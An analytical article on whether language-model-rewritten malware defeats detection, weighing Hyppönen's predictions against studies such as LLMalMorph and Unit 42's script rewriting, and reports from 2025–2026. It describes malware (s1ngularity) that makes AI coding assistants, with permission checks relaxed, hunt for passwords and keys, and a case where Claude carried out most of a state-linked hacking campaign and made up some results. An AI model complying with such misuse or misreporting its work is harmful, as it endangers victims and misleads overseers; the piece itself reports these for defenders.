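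Some evidence suggests that open models are good at finding security flaws. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI* describes early testing in which K3 found 23 of 26 known flaws. In the British and American tests, K3 failed to run its own code on the target through any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models succeeded with about 20. The two tests are not directly comparable, but if open models really are better at finding flaws than exploiting them, that is fairly good for defenders, who need to find a flaw to repair it but often don't need a working attack. Attackers also look for flaws, though, and K3.1 Pro's score suggests that open models will get better at exploiting them.

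The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, a newsletter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the view that open models are dangerous while guarded closed ones protect everyone. Hyppönen made a more careful argument, claiming one particular benefit for closed models, that their makers can cut people off. That benefit is real, but open models that can rewrite a simple virus are already on people's hard drives, and no one can recall them. Keeping future models closed could still deny attackers better help with finding and exploiting new flaws, but it would do much less against the self-rewriting malware that Hyppönen had in mind in 2023.

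## What still detects rewritten malware, and who reacts faster

In a 2023 article for Help Net Security, Hyppönen wrote that detecting malicious behaviour "is the best bet" against malware that rewrites itself with language models, and he thought the products that do it best also use machine learning. His advice is based on the assumption that a rewritten program is hard to recognise by its code, but he doesn't suggest in the article that behaviour-based detection would fail too. He worried more about speed. Defenders had automated their work years earlier while attackers still worked by hand, and he expected attackers to automate too.

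### Tests on rewritten malware

For *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers had an open-weight model rewrite ten Windows malware programs with public source code into 618 variants. They submitted the originals and variants to VirusTotal and Hybrid Analysis, a similar service. The scanners on both mostly judge a file by its code, without running it.

On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) set off fewer scanners than their originals. The table gives results for seven of the ten programs. The last column counts only variants that set off fewer scanners.

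| Malware | Type | Scanners that caught the original | Scanners that caught a variant, on average | Stealthier variants that still behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | Virus | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | Ransomware | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | Remote-control malware | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | Payment-terminal malware | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | General crimeware | 74% | 63% | 31% |
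| Babuk | Ransomware | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| Conti | Ransomware | 65% | 64% | 20% |

The shortest program, Exeinfector, has 230 lines and lost the most detections. Rewriting Conti, which has about 8,000 lines, hardly changed its average detection, and four fifths of the stealthier variants no longer behaved like Conti. Detection on Hybrid Analysis fell by similar amounts, for example from 88% to 81% for Dexter.

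These percentages are the share of scanners that detected each program, not the share of customers who were protected. When Dexter's rate falls from 83% to 72%, people who use a scanner that now misses it lose a layer of protection, and everyone else is as safe as before. For every program in the table except Exeinfector, the average variant was far from "undetectable", since at least half of the scanners still caught it without running it.

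A researcher also had to repair variants that would not compile, which took a little over a minute per variant on average. That would be a small obstacle for a criminal preparing an attack. But a virus that rewrites itself on a victim's computer has nobody to make the repairs, so the results apply better to attackers who rewrite their malware before sending it out.

The researchers counted a variant as working if it made nearly all the same calls to Windows as the original, in the same order. Such a variant differs from the original much more in its code than in its behaviour, so a monitor that watches those calls should still get most of the information it needs to detect it. This favours Hyppönen's advice, but it is only an inference, because the researchers did not test the variants against a behaviour-based product.

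Rewriting had a much larger effect on JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages. For *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Unit 42 had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts and discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. Unit 42's own detector, a deep-learning model that reads a script's code, changed its verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. On VirusTotal, scanners from thirteen security companies had flagged one password-stealing script, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later.

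The researchers could see their detector's scores while they rewrote the scripts. Attackers usually can't, so 88% is probably close to the worst case for that detector. The other companies' scanners missed the password stealer even though they weren't used in the rewriting, but that is a single example that Unit 42 chose to publish.

Unit 42 then retrained the detector on 10,000 rewritten scripts, which it made from samples dating from 2021 or earlier. The detection rate for real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10%. Defenders can evidently learn from attacking their own detectors, but Unit 42 did not report how well the retrained detector did against a fresh round of rewriting.

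Unit 42's detector used machine learning but still failed because it analysed code. *LLMalMorph* reports similar problems with three machine-learning classifiers, which were set to raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Two recognised none of the ten original programs, and the third recognised four. For those four, the most successful type of rewriting got between 50% and 91% of variants past the third classifier, although most combinations of program and rewriting got none past it. A company that follows Hyppönen's advice should therefore ask what a product's machine learning analyses, not just whether the product uses AI.

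Machine learning also has the drawback that staff may be unable to explain its verdicts. Hyppönen told CSO Online (2023) that customers call to ask why his company is blocking a program they wrote, and said, "We can't answer. The machine says so." Staff could still check the program by hand and let it through.

### What rewriting cannot hide

Several specialists think the subject is overblown. Kevin Henson, who reverse-engineers malware for IBM's X-Force team, told Kosinski in *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals* that defenders had already met code that changes its form. That is true, but they met only a handful of metamorphic viruses, so their experience is modest evidence that they could cope with thousands.

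Henson's colleague Ben Shipley made a better argument, that malware is "still going to behave like malware" whoever writes it. When Kosinski interviewed them, X-Force had found no AI-generated malware in real attacks. Others have since found plenty, but Shipley's argument doesn't depend on how much there is.

Wüest (2025), in *Agentic AI Malware*, a talk at the BSides conference in Las Vegas, listed further weaknesses of malware that has a model rewrite it:

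- Scanners can recognise the small program that starts the process.
- Requests to an online model are conspicuous, and so is the download of a model.
- Too much variation is suspicious in itself.

Security companies also judge files by reputation. A popular program looks the same on thousands of computers, so a file that exists on only one deserves a closer look. It isn't necessarily malware, since companies also write software for their own use.

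Google found PROMPTFLUX, the experimental malware that rewrites itself with Gemini, by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacts Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). According to Wüest's employer, the email security company xorlab, PROMPTSTEAL's developers had set its model to answer predictably so that it would make fewer mistakes. The model could in theory have written different commands on every victim's computer, but the commands were identical in 99% of cases, so signatures still worked. Attackers have to choose between code that varies and code that runs reliably, as writers of metamorphic viruses did twenty years ago.

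If an attacker has a model rewrite malware before sending it out, defenders have to rely mostly on behaviour and reputation to detect it. A newer argument is that behaviour is becoming unreliable too.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn hackers are using AI chatbots to write malware*, reported on attackers who describe the malware they want in plain language, and asked how defenders can spot an attack when they can use neither signatures nor behaviours. The concern has some basis, because behaviour-based products learn partly from earlier attacks, in which certain actions tend to follow one another. If a chatbot writes a new tool for each attack, the order of the actions may be as new as the code.

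Markovic (2026), in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, describes an August 2025 case in which attackers hid malware called s1ngularity in packages that programmers download. Like QUIETVAULT, it looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's computer and had them search for passwords and keys. It leaked about 2,000 of these secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. The malicious part is a request in English, which a program the victim trusts carries out. Coding assistants read files all day, so a monitor is unlikely to flag one for doing so.

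Malware that acts through trusted assistants weakens behaviour-based detection more than rewriting does, but does not defeat it. The malware ran the assistants with their usual permission checks relaxed and still had to send the stolen files off the computer, and a monitor can look for both. Any attack that does harm has to do something suspicious at some point. But defenders can no longer assume that a trusted program is doing what its owner wants.

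### A robot on both sides of the table

Hyppönen's employer began to automate its malware analysis in 2005. In 2023 he told Forcepoint that attackers were still slow by comparison. When defenders blocked a website that a gang was using, nobody in the gang noticed until the next morning, when someone registered a new domain name by hand and changed the settings. He compared this to table tennis between a person and a robot, which would become a match between two robots once attackers automated their side.

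At the end of 2023, in Delinea's *Year in Review & Future Trends with Mikko Hypponen*, Hyppönen said he expected a ransomware campaign that would run "completely hands-free". It would set up new control servers, register new domains, rewrite its emails and recompile its program files whenever defenders blocked the old ones. A language model helps with the emails and program files, but the other steps need only ordinary scripts, and he told Forcepoint that attackers "could have done it already".

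A rough calculation with invented figures shows why he cared so much about reaction time. Suppose defenders need an hour to block each new version of a gang's malware, and the gang needs 23 hours to replace it. The campaign works for one hour in every 24, or about 4% of the time. If automation cuts the replacement time to a minute, the campaign works for 60 minutes out of every 61, or 98% of the time. If defenders also cut their reaction time to a minute, that falls to 50%. A gang can therefore gain a great deal from automation even if its malware gets no better.

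The calculation assumes that defenders must discover each version before they can block it. If a product recognises the behaviour of a version nobody has seen before, it blocks that version at once, so it hardly matters how quickly the gang can produce another. Hyppönen did not put it this way, but his advice on behaviour is probably the best answer to his worry about speed.

Hyppönen was not sure that defenders would win. At his employer's Sphere conference in Helsinki, he said that companies like his, which sold automated defences, had an edge but might find out tomorrow whether it was enough, according to SC Magazine UK's *Mikko*. He told Forcepoint that he only hoped defenders were ahead, and that nobody would know until automated campaigns arrived.

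Full automation on the defenders' side has its own risks. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat research at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that a person on her team reviews every conclusion before it goes out. This catches mistakes like those Hyppönen's customers complained about, but it means the process is no longer fully automated. Kaye also reported that advertising fraud campaigns which used to involve tens of apps now involve hundreds, with new ones appearing much faster. This is a kind of automation too, but the apps tend to look mass-produced and share technical features, which should help defenders catch them in groups.

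In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that attackers reached machine speed long before language models. He points to SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm that doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. He also estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

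Hutchins is right about spreading, but Hyppönen was talking about reacting to defenders, and Slammer did not replace anything when they blocked it. Worms like Slammer have also become unusual. According to Gonzales (2025), in *Black Hat 2025*, Hyppönen said in his keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that malware almost never spreads automatically any more. The criminal market gives Hutchins a stronger objection. Gangs can already buy malware from specialists, along with services that repackage it to look different, so they have less need to build something with AI. Some of the work that Hyppönen described as manual was therefore for sale before language models could do it. Hutchins has seen the internal systems of large criminal operations, so his view that most attackers have not adopted generative AI deserves some weight.

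The two men also disagree about the remedy. Hyppönen told Forcepoint that it would be "AI against AI" and that defenders had no other way to fight automated campaigns. Pontus Johnson, a professor at KTH in Stockholm, made much the same case to Widerberg (2026), in *Efter nya cyberhoten*, saying that human defenders cannot keep up. MalwareTech argues that the defences which stop even the fastest attacks need no AI. If a company has repaired the flaw that a worm uses, the worm's speed doesn't matter. But repairs don't stop malware that can spread without a software flaw. Emotet, one of Hutchins's own examples, spread by emailing its victims' contacts, who trusted the sender.

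### Are defenders ahead?

IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* quotes Hyppönen as saying in his keynote that AI is "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers". Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, describes the speech as optimistic.

Hyppönen's evidence was that language models were finding security flaws nobody had known about, so many that he was "already losing count". IT Brew cited researchers at Berkeley who had used AI to find 15 such flaws in 188 open-source projects. Finding a flaw before criminals do is valuable, but it is weak evidence of who would react faster in an automated campaign. Ian Paterson, the head of the security company Plurilock, thought attackers "definitely have an edge" because no compliance department slows them down.

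Three months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. This was much closer to a fully automated attack than anything Hyppönen had described seeing. But Claude was breaking into networks, whereas the automated campaign he described would replace malware and domains that defenders had blocked. Claude also made up some of its results, and Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts.

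Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, which covers the year to June 2026, challenges his optimism more directly. As Markovic summarises it, the company expects attackers to benefit from AI first and defenders to have to hurry to catch up. The median time between the discovery of a flaw in the wild and a working attack on it has fallen to well under 24 hours. Organisations repair flaws more slowly than AI finds them, so Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to accumulate for several years. Attacks on programs exposed to the internet accounted for 24% of the break-ins its staff investigated, up from 15% a year earlier.

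Microsoft sells security products, and the rise to 24% does not show how many of those attackers used AI. But the report exposes a gap in Hyppönen's argument. Finding a flaw first protects nobody until defenders have written a fix and customers have installed it, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), reports of flaws in Microsoft's products have risen ninefold since advanced models arrived. Criminals also use language models to find flaws. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes a case, reported by Google, in which hackers used one to find an unknown flaw in a popular website administration tool.

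Sandle (2026), in *With AI-powered cyberattacks accelerating, defenders must adapt*, expects familiar attacks carried out faster and by far fewer people, a view between Hutchins's and Microsoft's. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. It is less reassuring for defenders than it might seem, because a familiar attack still works if it arrives before they repair the flaw.

Hyppönen was still optimistic in 2026, though he put it more carefully. In ICTbusiness' *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software*, he said that generative AI may be a rare exception to the rule that attackers lead, and that attackers still seemed slightly behind. His reason was that practically all security companies were investing heavily in it, though investment alone doesn't show results. He also called models that find unknown flaws faster than people "great and awful at the same time". Despite his talk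 of AI against AI, his practical advice was close to Hutchins's. He said companies should find out which computers they own, including coffee machines and security cameras, and keep them all patched.
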